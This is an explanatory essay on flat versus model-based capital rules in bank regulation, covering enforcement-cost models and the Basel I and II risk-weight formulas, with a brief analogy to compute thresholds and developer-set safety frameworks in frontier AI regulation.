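# Simple fixed rules and detailed model-based rules when regulators cannot verify compliance

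## What flat rules and model-based rules are

A regulator who wants firms to guard against a danger has to decide how closely to match the requirement to the danger each firm poses. A flat rule sets a single requirement for a broad class of firms or activities. A model-based rule varies the requirement with an estimate of risk, which often comes from the firm itself because a firm usually knows its own business best. Bank regulators have tried both, and the choice is easiest to see in a single bank.

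A flat rule is a requirement that the regulator sets at the same level for everyone in a broad class, whatever their individual risk. For example, a regulator might require every bank to fund at least 10 per cent of any loan with its owners' money rather than borrowed money. If a bank lends $100 to an established company that will almost certainly repay, and $100 to a start-up that may well not and so pays a higher interest rate, it needs $10 from its owners for each loan.

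Suppose the regulator keeps the 10 per cent but first multiplies each loan by a risk weight, a percentage meant to reflect how risky the loan is. The bank works out the weight with its own statistical model. If the model gives 40 per cent for the established company and 160 per cent for the start-up, the bank needs $4 of owners' money for the safe loan and $16 for the risky one. The total is still $20, but most of it is now held against the riskier loan. This is a model-based rule, meaning a requirement whose size depends on a risk estimate from the regulated firm's own model.

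Under the flat rule, the start-up loan earns more interest than the safe loan and ties up no more of the owners' money, so the bank has a reason to make more loans like it and fewer safe ones. Economists use the term risk shifting for a move into riskier activities that carry the same regulatory charge as safer ones. The model-based rule removes that incentive but gives the bank a reason to understate risk. If the bank's analysts revise their estimate and the start-up's weight falls from 160 to 100 per cent, the bank's total requirement drops from $20 to $14, even though the start-up is as likely to fail as before. Under the flat rule, the same revision would have saved the bank nothing. Under-reporting means reporting less risk than there is, whether through fraud, favourable modelling choices or neglect of bad news.

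The Basel accords, which are international agreements on bank capital, moved from a nearly flat rule towards a model-based one. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig liken the first accord to a "simple flat tax". They describe the second as relying on risk models "designed and calibrated by banks themselves", which supervisors then approve.

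### Bank capital

The owners' money in the example is the bank's capital. A capital requirement is the minimum share of its assets that the bank must fund with capital. The bank's balance sheet lists what it owns on one side and where the money came from on the other.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loan | $100 | Deposits | $180 |
| Risky loan | $100 | Capital | $20 |
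| Total | $200 | Total | $200 |

In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon explain that capital is a source of funds, which the bank has lent out along with the deposits. They warn that the common talk of banks "holding" capital wrongly suggests that the $20 is sitting in a vault.

Capital is special because it absorbs losses. Suppose the start-up fails and the bank gets back only $85 of its $100. The bank's assets are now worth $185, so it can still pay depositors the $180 it owes them, but the owners' stake has shrunk from $20 to $5. Shareholders are not promised any specific payment, so they absorb losses automatically as long as the bank pays its debts (Admati, 2015). If the owners had put in only $10 and depositors $190, the same failure would have left the bank insolvent, owing $5 more than its assets were worth.

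Banks hold capital to absorb losses larger than they expected. They can recover the losses they do expect through the interest they charge. Farag and his co-authors imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing. Ignoring its other costs, the bank breaks even by charging the other 95 a little over 5 per cent. If fifteen default instead, capital has to absorb the extra losses. With enough past data a bank can arguably estimate its average loss, but the size of the rare, large losses that capital must cover is much harder to predict. A model-based rule therefore relies on the bank's estimates of the losses for which there is the least experience to check them against.

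Without regulation, banks tend to choose less capital than is good for everyone else. Suppose a bank can invest in a venture that is equally likely to gain $20 or lose $30. The venture loses $5 on average, but the bank's owners cannot lose more than their stake. If their stake is $4, they gain $20 half the time and lose $4 the other half, for an average profit of $8, while whoever guarantees the deposits loses $13 on average. The owners would break even with a stake of $20, and with a stake of $30 they would bear the whole loss and turn the venture down.

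Ordinary lenders would anticipate this and charge a thinly capitalised bank more, or take their money elsewhere. Deposit insurance weakens that check. The US deposit insurer, the FDIC (2023), acknowledges that insured depositors face no loss and have little incentive to withdraw, so risks can build up over time at banks that rely on them. This problem is called moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears the consequences, and the FDIC lists capital requirements among the tools against it. Large uninsured lenders also have less reason to monitor a bank's risk if they expect a bailout. Admati (2014) describes such implicit guarantees as essentially free insurance on a bank's debts. Lenders have some grounds for expecting bailouts. When depositors ran from Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS. According to the Niskanen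 Center's *Bailouts Forever*, the package included liquidity support with a government guarantee of up to 100 billion francs and a further guarantee of up to 9 billion against certain losses.

How much capital requirements cost society is disputed, and the answer affects how far a regulator should go to make them precise. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, a primer for the US Congress updated in July 2026, describes a trade-off: capital protects against losses but constrains lending and growth. Admati (2024), in a letter to US regulators, argues that well-designed requirements cost society little or nothing, and that banks resist them because debt lets them push risks and costs onto others. If she is right, requiring too much capital for a safe loan does less harm than bankers claim, and regulators could simply set a flat rule high. Risk shifting would still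 be a problem, because as long as the bank's owners see capital as expensive, requiring the same amount for both loans encourages them to choose the risky one.

### Detail, authorship and timing

People arguing about "simple" and "complex" regulation often conflate three things that can vary separately: how finely a rule distinguishes between cases, who supplies the numbers in it, and when its requirements are decided.

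*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) illustrates fineness with pollution penalties. If every pollutant carries the same penalty, set to match the average harm, the penalty is too weak for the worst substances and too harsh for the mildest. Separate penalties correct both errors, but they give the government more to write, firms more to learn, and enforcers more to test. The same problem arises with the bank's two loans, since $10 is too little capital for one and too much for the other.

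Timing is the subject of an older debate among lawyers about "rules" and "standards". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, reserves the word "rule" for a command whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, and "standard" for one whose content a court or official settles afterwards. A list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances", with a judge to decide later what was hazardous, is a standard. Rules generally cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and to apply. (In phrases such as "AI safety standard" the word has its everyday meaning of a published requirement.)

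Kaplow thinks rules fixed in advance can be at least as subtle as standards, even though a judge applying a standard can in principle weigh everything. Tax codes and many safety regulations, for example, are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked, without further guidance, what tax or what precautions were appropriate.

A rule can also be detailed without the firm supplying any of the numbers. Most US banks take their risk weights from a table that regulators wrote, known as the standardised approach. Only the nine largest US institutions have to use the more complex advanced approach. The Congressional Research Service's primer gives examples from the table: 0 per cent for US government bonds, 50 per cent for most first mortgages on homes, 100 per cent for most lending to companies, and 150 per cent for certain loans more than 90 days overdue. The arithmetic is the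 same as in the model-based example. With a 6 per cent requirement and a 20 per cent weight, $100 of assets needs $1.20 of capital, but the bank's own opinion of the borrower does not affect the result.

A table with a few broad classes is still a flat rule within each class. Adding rows makes the classes narrower but never makes the rule model-based.

| Requirement | How fine | Who supplies the numbers | When the content is settled |
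|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of every loan | Coarse | Regulator | In advance |
| Regulator's table of risk weights | Finer with each added class | Regulator | In advance |
| Risk weights from the bank's own model | As fine as the model allows | Bank, with a supervisor's approval | Method in advance, numbers as the bank updates its estimates |
| "Keep adequate capital" | Open | Supervisor or court | Afterwards |

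A regulator who finds a flat rule too crude does not have to let the firm do the calibration, but the intermediate option also has faults. Banks can still shift toward riskier assets within each class. Before the 2008 crisis, they bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these promised a higher return than other assets with the same risk weight, and the losses were unexpectedly large. Banks also still report the facts that determine a loan's class. A lender can keep a loan from ever becoming 90 days overdue by repeatedly giving a struggling borrower more time. Admati's letter mentions this practice, "extend and pretend", as a way of hiding losses on commercial property.

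### Verification and the cost of enforcement

Verification means that someone other than the regulated firm checks whether a report or a claim of compliance is true. Enforcement cost is the cost of finding a violation plus the cost of proving it, and the two can differ widely.

Under the 10 per cent flat rule, finding a violation and proving it are nearly the same task. An examiner adds up the bank's loans, takes 10 per cent of the total, and compares the result with the owners' stake. If the stake is too small, the same calculation serves as proof of the violation.

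Now suppose the bank reports that each of 100 start-ups has a 1 per cent probability of default (PD) within a year, and three of them default. The examiner has found grounds for suspicion with little effort. But if the bank's estimate was right and the start-ups fail independently of one another, three or more would still default in about 8 years out of 100. The bank can also say that this was a bad year for start-ups generally. To prove under-reporting, the examiner would need many more years of data, or perhaps the bank's internal record of which models it tried and dropped. Other violations are hard to find but easy to prove. An examiner may search for months for a loan that the bank has kept off its books, and then need only the signed contract to prove the violation.

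The burden of proof depends partly on the law. In 1983 a US appeals court held that a bank's low capital ratios were not enough by themselves to justify an order against it. Congress responded that November by giving regulators clear authority over capital levels, and a 1991 law attached consequences to particular ratios. One of these is a leverage ratio, which divides capital by total exposure without risk weights. The basic US version divides Tier 1 capital, the kinds best able to absorb losses, by the bank's total assets less certain deductions. A bank whose leverage ratio falls below 4 per cent counts as undercapitalised, may not pay dividends, and has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital.

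Regulators still have to verify a bank's capital under a flat rule, and accounting conventions can overstate it. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, held securities that had lost value, and according to Admati, the losses stayed hidden until the bank had to sell some of them. A leverage ratio computed from such accounts would have been too high. But a flat rule leaves regulators with less to check, because a model-based rule requires both a reliable capital figure and a reliable risk estimate for every loan.

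Kaplow observes in an encyclopedia entry that fine distinctions in the law change behaviour only if enforcement reproduces them. If officials sort cases into categories more or less at random, the effect is much the same as if the law had never drawn the distinctions. Kaplow also notes that where firms report on themselves, which is efficient when they know far more than the government does, greater precision leads some of them to gather information solely to work out how best to report. Both points suggest that the cruder rule can be preferable when compliance is expensive to check, even if the finer rule is better in theory.

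### The same choice in AI safety

Governments face a version of this choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The counterpart of the flat rule is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model above which legal duties apply. The counterpart of the bank's own model is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Such a policy is a developer-calibrated standard, meaning an AI safety standard whose thresholds, tests or safeguards are chosen by the developer it binds. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, likewise treat how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it as separate decisions. They recommend starting mainly from high-level principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers comply.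 They assume that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices, but also that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The first assumption favors giving developers discretion and the second favors limiting it, as with a bank that knows its borrowers better than any examiner but saves money by calling them safe. The question is whether developer-calibrated standards can do better than coarse rules while outsiders find compliance hard to verify, and what bank regulators' experience implies about the answer.

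## How the cost of checking can favour a cruder rule

Economists have usually preferred taxes to fixed limits for curbing a harmful activity. Kaplow and Shavell, in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, defend that preference for cases where the government knows little about what it would cost firms to cut back. If every firm pays for the harm it does, firms that gain less than the harm give up the activity and firms that gain more pay and carry on, so officials don't have to work out which firms are which. By the same reasoning, a model-based capital rule ought to beat a flat one, because it also makes the charge follow the risk.

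The argument so far assumes that firms pay what they owe. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) consider what happens when regulators have to catch those that don't. One of their examples is the blue law, which bans selling alcohol on Sundays. A government could instead put an extra tax on Sunday sales, so that people who badly wanted alcohol could still buy it. But a shopkeeper could avoid the tax by recording Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to prove it. To enforce the ban, the inspector only has to drive past on Sunday to see whether the shop is open.

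### Three cases

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, every firm that operates does the same harm, t, to other people. Some firms gain B from operating and the others gain b, where b < t < B. Ideally the B firms would operate and the b firms would close, but the government cannot tell them apart. It can ban the activity, or it can charge a tax equal to t and let firms decide whether to operate. A firm that breaks either rule and loses in court pays a fine, Z.

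An enforcer may be an inspector who wants promotion, an environmentalist who would like to stop all pollution, or a competitor. Each gains A from a conviction and does not care whether the firm's activity was worth the harm. Proving a violation in court costs the enforcer c. Under the ban, that is the only cost, because anyone can see that a firm is operating. Under the tax, an operating firm may well have paid, and finding out costs the enforcer a further K.

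Enforcers will therefore prosecute under the ban whenever A is greater than c. Under the tax, an investigation can bring in at most A − c, and only if the firm has cheated, so nobody will spend K on one unless A is greater than K + c.

Suppose that 40 per cent of firms gain 10 from operating, the rest gain 1, and each operating firm causes harm of 6. Welfare is the firms' gains minus the harm, averaged over all firms. If every firm operates, welfare is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 − 6, or −1.4. If every firm closes, it is zero. If only the firms that gain 10 operate, it is 0.4 × (10 − 6), or 1.6.

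| Enforcer's gain from a conviction | What enforcers will enforce | Best policy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A below c | Neither rule | Leave the industry alone | −1.4 |
| A between c and K + c | The ban only | Ban | 0 |
| A above K + c | Either rule | Tax | 1.6 |

Now let A be 5 and c be 2. If finding an unpaid tax costs 4, the tax will be enforced only if the enforcer gains more than 6, so firms would ignore it and welfare would be −1.4. The ban will be enforced if the gain is above 2. With a fine of 12, the ban closes every firm, including the 40 per cent whose activity was worth having, but it is still the better policy. If finding an unpaid tax costs only 1, and the firms and the harm are unchanged, the gain needed to enforce the tax falls to 3 and the tax beats the ban by 1.6.

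Even an enforceable tax leaves some evasion. If every firm paid, investigations would never lead to a conviction, so enforcers would stop investigating and firms would have no reason to pay. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. An enforcer is indifferent about investigating when the share of operating firms that evade, multiplied by A − c, equals K. That share is therefore K/(A − c), or a third when K is 1. (The working-paper version gives this as the share that pays, which must be a slip, since an enforcer earns nothing from a firm that has paid.) A firm is indifferent about paying when the tax equals the fine multiplied by the chance of an investigation. That chance is therefore t/Z, so with a tax of 6 and a fine of 12, half of enforcers investigate.

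The evasion does no damage here because a firm that cheats expects to lose 6 in fines, the same as the tax it avoided, so firms that gain only 1 still close. Stranlund, Chavez and Villena (2009), who study pollution taxes that are costly to enforce, argue, however, that the best policy makes every firm comply, except possibly where the regulator can target inspections using visible signs of each firm's emissions. Stranlund (2010) describes a few other exceptions, such as when larger violations are more likely to bring a penalty. In both papers, the regulator chooses an enforcement strategy for society's benefit. Full compliance cannot last in Glaeser and Shleifer's model because enforcers look only for cases that pay.

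Glaeser and Shleifer also leave the enforcers' costs out of welfare because they assume these are transfers, but time spent going through a firm's books is a real cost. With K at 1 and one enforcer for each operating firm, investigations and court cases would cost about 0.33 averaged over all firms, and welfare under the tax would fall from 1.6 to about 1.27. Enforcing the ban costs nothing once every firm has closed. Counting these costs favours the ban a little, but not enough to reverse the result in this example.

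### What the result depends on

In the middle case, the ban is better only because an unrestrained industry does more harm than good, which Glaeser and Shleifer assume. If the share of firms gaining 10 were 60 per cent rather than 40 per cent, welfare without any enforcement would be 0.4, and the ban would eliminate that gain. The break-even share is five-ninths, or about 56 per cent, above which a government that cannot enforce the tax should leave the industry alone.

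The result also requires violations of the ban to be easy to see. If firms could operate in secret, finding them would also be costly, and the ban would lose some or all of its advantage. A bank can evade a flat capital rule in this way by keeping a loan off its books. On the other hand, the model assumes that violations of either rule cost the same to prove, when a dishonest default estimate is much harder to prove than a shortfall under a flat capital rule. Suppose proof costs 2 under the flat rule and 5 under the detailed one. Then an enforcer who gains 5 from proving a violation will never pursue one under the detailed rule, even if forming a suspicion costs almost nothing.

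If anyone can see that a firm is operating, the government also has a cheaper option than the ban: it could fine every operating firm 6 instead of 12. Firms that gain 10 would stay open and pay, firms that gain 1 would close, and welfare would reach 1.6 without anyone spending K. This amounts to selling licences. Glaeser and Shleifer answer that a licence that charges for each unit of harm is difficult to design, and that firms can forge licences and bribe inspectors. A passer-by can tell that a liquor shop is open, but not how many bottles it has sold. The argument for the ban therefore best fits activities that are easy to see but hard to measure.

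A flat capital requirement is closer to such a licence than to a ban. It charges the bank for each dollar it lends, which an examiner can count. It also lets banks keep lending, so it wastes far less than a ban would. But in the model, every operating firm does the same harm, so risk shifting is left out. A bank that shifts into riskier loans breaks no rule, so the low cost of finding violations does not help prevent the resulting harm.

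Evasion of the detailed rule also does more damage in banking than in the model. When a polluter evades its tax and is later fined, the fine makes up for the unpaid tax. When a bank understates its risk, it is short of capital when losses arrive, and a later fine reduces that capital further. So if a third of banks under-reported, the outcome would be worse than if all of them had reported accurately. Comparing flat and model-based capital rules therefore requires weighing the harm from risk shifting against the harm from under-reporting, and the model provides no way to tell which is larger.

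Firms also find ways around crude limits. When the Mexican government restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks kept borrowing through elaborate swap contracts with Western counterparties. Glaeser and Shleifer, who give this example, do not think it is an argument for taxes, because a more elaborate scheme may do even worse where enforcement is poor. That is plausible, but they do not derive it from the model. It depends on whether firms find it easier to get around the crude rule than to cheat on the detailed one, which is likely to vary by industry.

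### Paying enforcers more

If a detailed rule fails because enforcers gain too little from a conviction, the obvious remedy is to pay them more. When K is 4, raising A from 5 to anything above 6 would make the tax enforceable and lift welfare from 0 to 1.6. Some laws do something similar by awarding triple damages or rewarding whistle-blowers.

Glaeser and Shleifer accept that this can work only within limits. A larger reward also tempts enforcers to bring illegitimate cases, and courts will convict more innocent firms. The danger seems greater under a detailed rule, where an honest firm can easily look guilty. An enforcer who stood to gain a large reward might bring a case whenever a bank had an unlucky year for defaults. A simple rule also makes it easier for judges and superiors to check the enforcer's work.

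A reward just above the threshold still leaves most operating firms evading the tax. With K at 4 and A at 6.5, 89 per cent would evade it, and A would have to reach 10 to bring the share down to half. Evasion is harmless in the model, but it would not be harmless for bank capital.

An enforcer who earns money from each case may not want to deter cheating. Coşgel, Etkes and Miceli (2010) point out that a monopoly enforcer who tries to maximise net revenue ignores the social benefit of deterrence and so enforces too little. A government that counts convictions may not notice this. In the model in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, several intensities of monitoring lead to the same number of detections. For example, an inspector who catches a tenth of 100 cheats reports ten cases, and so does one who catches half of 20.

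### Rules that outsiders can enforce

Glaeser and Shleifer think their argument is especially strong where private people do the enforcing, because such people can spot a breach of a visible limit with almost no effort but would find it too hard to detect an unpaid tax. Neighbours notice a building that breaks the zoning law, but they have no way of knowing whether the builder has paid the city for the nuisance. Competitors report illegal fishing and hunting for similar reasons.

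Many more people can therefore help enforce a visible rule, and some of them may gain much more from a conviction than an official would. A single illegal liquor shop, for example, may matter much more to the family next door than to an inspector's career. Glaeser and Shleifer mention the argument that a government with little capacity to enforce its laws should write such rules and let private parties enforce them.

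Outsiders who report violations have their own motives, and a firm may report a rival only to get rid of it. A clear limit reduces the harm such a report can do, because the rival is either over the limit or not. If the rule depends on an estimate that can be disputed, an accusation alone could leave the rival defending itself for years.

Anyone, including depositors, investors and journalists, can divide the capital on a bank's published balance sheet by its assets and see whether the bank has too little capital. The accounts may be wrong, as Silicon Valley Bank's were, but outsiders can still calculate the ratio. They cannot recompute a bank's estimates of default without its loan files, so a model-based rule leaves the supervisor to check compliance almost alone.

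### Waiting for the harm

The ban and the tax both require someone to check on firms whether or not anything has gone wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that holding firms liable for negligence is inherently cheaper, because a court examines a firm's precautions only if an accident happens. If the precautions fell short, the firm must pay for the harm.

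In Shavell's example, a sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and cuts the risk of fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of harm on average and are worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has installed them costs $500.

Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 per restaurant. Under the negligence rule, a restaurant without sprinklers faces a 4 per cent chance of paying $100,000, an expected loss of $4,000, so it will spend $2,000 on sprinklers to avoid that. Only 1 per cent of restaurants with sprinklers have fires, so checking only after a fire costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

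Random inspections remove most of the difference in cost. If the fine is also $100,000, inspectors need to visit only 2 per cent of restaurants to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10. Liability is still cheaper because installing sprinklers cuts a restaurant's chance of being in court from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, while its chance of being inspected stays at 2 per cent.

If officials have to check every firm in advance, a high cost of checking favours a crude rule. Courts that check only after an accident have fewer firms to examine, so they can be thorough. Shavell suggests that a court would consider whether a restaurant had hung paper decorations too close to hot halogen lamps, which a fire code might not cover. In his example, enforcing the sprinkler requirement is worthwhile if each check costs less than $100,000 through the courts, $50,000 through random inspections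 or $1,000 through universal inspections. Costly checking may therefore be a reason to judge firms in detail after an accident, as well as a reason to give them a simple rule beforehand.

To isolate the effect of timing, Shavell assumes that courts and regulators judge equally well at equal cost, and that firms can pay, though many cannot. A restaurant with only $10,000 would expect to lose 4 per cent of that, or $400, so it would not spend $2,000 on sprinklers. An inspector who was certain to visit could still get them installed by threatening any fine above $2,000 that the restaurant could afford. Liability is also less effective when victims find it hard to prove what caused the harm. Shavell therefore recommends using regulation and liability together.

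Banks are close to the worst case for relying on liability alone. A bank imposes losses on its depositors or their insurer only when its own capital has run out, and by then it has nothing left to pay damages with. A court could fine a bank that survived or pursue the managers of one that failed, but the losses from a large failure would far exceed what the managers could pay.

Firms that can pay a penalty may still avoid paying it. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argued that liability is easy to subvert because it relies on large, infrequent payments. By subversion they mean bribing or intimidating judges and regulators, or delaying a trial or a payment. A firm that can escape any penalty by spending a certain sum will spend it rather than pay a larger penalty.

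Their formulas imply that the penalty under the negligence rule must be at least $50,000 to make a restaurant spend $2,000 to avoid a 4 per cent chance of paying it. If an inspector has an even chance of catching a restaurant without sprinklers, a fine of $4,000 is enough. If a restaurant could escape any penalty by spending $20,000 on delay and influence, inspections with the $4,000 fine would still work, but the negligence rule would fail. The cheaper option of inspecting only 2 per cent of restaurants would also fail, because it requires a fine of $100,000. A regulator who wants fines small enough to collect has to inspect often, which in this example costs $250 per restaurant instead of $5 or $10.

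Regulation is again the cruder instrument, because the regulator in this model cannot tell which firms would benefit from the precaution, so it requires every firm to take it. Ignoring inspection costs, a rule requiring sprinklers everywhere beats having no rule only if more than two-thirds of restaurants would be safer with them. When that condition holds and firms can subvert the courts, Glaeser and Shleifer prefer the "cruder but enforceable" system.

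Glaeser and Shleifer use the argument to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. Firms had grown enormously, but the cost of subverting a court had not grown in proportion, so the largest firms had the most to gain from doing it. They cite estimates that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and nothing in about 40 per cent of cases. They also compare the Czech Republic and Poland in the 1990s. The Czech Republic left its securities markets largely to the courts, and the markets collapsed amid widespread fraud. Poland set up an independent commission to enforce strict rules, and its stock market grew quickly.

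These histories are consistent with the argument but do not test it, because two countries can differ in many ways, and Glaeser and Shleifer accept that redistribution played some part in the American reforms. Regulators can also be subverted, and industries captured many of them later in the twentieth century. Where firms can subvert both regulators and courts, Glaeser and Shleifer think it may be best to have no rule at all.

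## How Basel I and Basel II set a bank's capital

Basel I applied a nearly flat rule and Basel II later applied a model-based one to the same kinds of loan, so it is possible to work out what each required of a bank and what the bank could gain by responding to it. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors that in 1988 came from twelve industrial countries, wrote both accords. An accord has no legal force until a country writes it into its own rules. Around 100 countries had done that with Basel I by the time of the Committee's ten-year review, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999).

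### Five weights and 8 per cent

Under the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), known as Basel I, a bank sorted its assets into classes with risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent. It then added up the weighted amounts and needed capital of at least 8 per cent of the total. These were the main classes:

| Risk weight | What it covered | Capital per €100 |
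|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | €0 |
| 20% | Loans to OECD banks; loans of up to a year to banks elsewhere | €1.60 |
| 50% | Mortgages on homes that the borrower lives in or lets | €4 |
| 100% | Loans to companies; loans of over a year to banks outside the OECD | €8 |

Supervisors could choose from several weights, including 10 per cent, for local authorities and similar public bodies in their own country. The Committee deliberately kept the number of classes small. It admitted to "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to use the weights as a guide to pricing loans.

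Under Basel I, a supervisor only had to check facts stated in the contract for most loans: who the borrower was, where it was based, how long the loan ran and whether a home secured it. The borrower's financial health did not affect the requirement, so a loan to the country's strongest manufacturer and a loan to a struggling restaurant chain both needed €8 of capital per €100 lent.

Checking the capital itself was harder. At least half had to be tier 1, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, which the Committee favoured partly because they are visible in published accounts. The rest, tier 2, could include reserves against losses the bank had not yet identified, but not against known losses. The Committee conceded that supervisors could not always tell the two apart. If its members failed to agree on a sharper definition, a simple cap would apply instead, and banks could count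 such reserves only up to 1.25 per cent of their weighted assets.

The average ratio of capital to weighted assets at major banks in the Committee's countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Jackson and colleagues could not tell how much of this rise was due to the accord, because investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital, and a common measure made weak banks easier for investors to spot.

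### Getting round the weights

Under Basel I, a bank could lower its charge without misreporting anything, by changing what it held. Since every company loan carried the same weight, it could lend to riskier companies at higher interest. Jackson and colleagues considered more than 130 research papers and called the evidence on how far banks did this inconclusive, because researchers had so little data for measuring the risk of a bank's assets.

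Evidence from insurers is clearer. *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation*, a review for the Bank of England by Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta (2018), describes a study by Becker and Ivashina of insurers' corporate bonds. Within each regulatory class, insurers favoured the riskier bonds with higher yields, and the insurers with the least capital to spare did so most. Pension funds and mutual funds, which have no capital requirements, showed no such preference.

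Banks could also exploit the boundaries between classes. A loan to a bank outside the OECD needed €1.60 of capital per €100 if it ran for a year or less and €8 if it ran for longer. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that this encouraged short-term lending between banks and so contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997–98. The weights clearly favoured short loans, but lenders also like such loans because they can withdraw quickly, so it is hard to establish how much the accord contributed. Promises to lend had a similar boundary. A bank needed €4 million of capital to promise a company €100 million for thirteen months but none to promise it for twelve, and it could renew the twelve-month promise at the end of the year.

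Securitisation let a bank sell the loans for which Basel I required too much capital. The bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company, which pays for them by issuing bonds to investors. Suppose a bank has €50 million of safe company loans and €50 million of risky ones. Basel I required €4 million of capital for each half, or €8 million in total. Under the formula that the Committee later adopted for Basel II, the safe half needs about €1.2 million and the risky half about €4.6 million, or €5.8 million in total. If the bank sold the safe half, Basel I required only €4 million, about €0.6 million less than the remaining loans needed under the formula.

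The Committee had anticipated a simple version of this, so a bank that sold loans but agreed to bear their losses still had to count them in full. Banks turned to more elaborate ways of supporting the bonds. By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had about $200 billion of non-mortgage securitisations outstanding, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Jackson and colleagues cautioned that banks also securitised loans for other reasons, but thought the practice was making the capital ratio less meaningful for some banks. Methods like these, which cut the requirement without an equal cut in risk, are called regulatory capital arbitrage. Jones (2000) discusses them in *Emerging problems with the Basle Capital Accord*.

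Supervisors could see and count these sales. They had nothing to punish, however, because the banks had complied with the rule.

### What Basel II left to the bank

From 1996, the Basel Committee let banks use their own models to set capital against trading losses. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), known as Basel II, extended the idea to loans. Banks could stay on the standardised approach, in which some of the regulators' weights now depended on rating agencies' grades for borrowers. Or they could apply to use the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which the bank's own estimates determined the weights.

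An IRB bank ranks its borrowers, groups them into grades, and estimates the average probability of default (PD) for each grade. In the foundation version, that is the only estimate it makes, and supervisors supply standard values for everything else. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates three other quantities:

- loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan it will fail to recover if the borrower defaults;
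- exposure at default, the amount the borrower will owe by then, including credit lines it has yet to draw on;
- maturity, the effective length of the loan in years.

The Committee wrote the formula that turns these estimates into a risk weight, and every IRB bank uses it.

A supervisor must approve a bank's models before the bank can use them to set its capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how this worked in Germany from 2007. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, and only once they felt comfortable with each, which often meant waiting for more data. Many banks had over 100 models with thousands of parameters, which the banks had to keep recalibrating and supervisors had to keep monitoring. Only the largest banks found the expense worthwhile.

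Under Basel I, an examiner checked that a loan was to a company, but under IRB the examiner also has to judge whether the model ranks companies correctly, whether the past data resemble the present loans, and whether the PD for each grade is right.

### The formula for company loans

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the formula. In its model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes at the end of the year. The value of those assets depends partly on the economy, which affects every borrower, and partly on events specific to the company. The formula calculates the share of borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, and requires enough capital to cover that year's losses beyond those of an average year.

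With the terms rearranged a little, the capital needed for each euro of exposure is:

LGD × (D − PD) × maturity factor

D is the chance of default in the very bad year:

D = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

G converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. For a PD of 0.1 per cent, G(PD) is −3.09, so the company defaults only if its assets end up at least 3.09 standard deviations below their expected value. G(0.999) is 3.09 and represents the severity of the bad year. N converts the result back into a probability.

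R is the correlation, the share of the variation in a company's assets that comes from the economy and not from its own luck. The Committee fixed it as a function of PD:

R = 0.24 − 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD))

The correlation runs from 24 per cent for the safest companies to 12 per cent for the riskiest, because supervisors' data suggested that risky companies more often fail for reasons specific to them. Companies with annual sales below €50 million get a lower correlation for the same reason, which lowers their risk weight.

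The formula subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover average losses from interest and provisions. The last term raises the requirement for longer loans, whose borrowers have more time to deteriorate. With M as the maturity in years:

maturity factor = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The factor is 1 for a one-year loan. The table below shows the calculation for a safe loan and a risky loan, each with a maturity of 2.5 years.

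| | Who supplies it | Safe loan | Risky loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Bank | 0.1% | 2% |
| Correlation, R | Committee's formula | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| Default rate in the bad year, D | Committee's formula | 3.4% | 19.0% |
| LGD | Supervisor, or bank in the advanced version | 45% | 45% |
| Maturity factor | Committee's formula | 1.59 | 1.20 |
| Capital per €100 | | €2.37 | €9.19 |
| Risk weight (capital ÷ 8%) | | 29.65% | 114.86% |

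The two risk weights match those in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a reprint of an annex to the accord. The Committee scaled up the formula's output so that banks in its member countries would need about as much capital in total as under Basel I. The figures here omit that adjustment.

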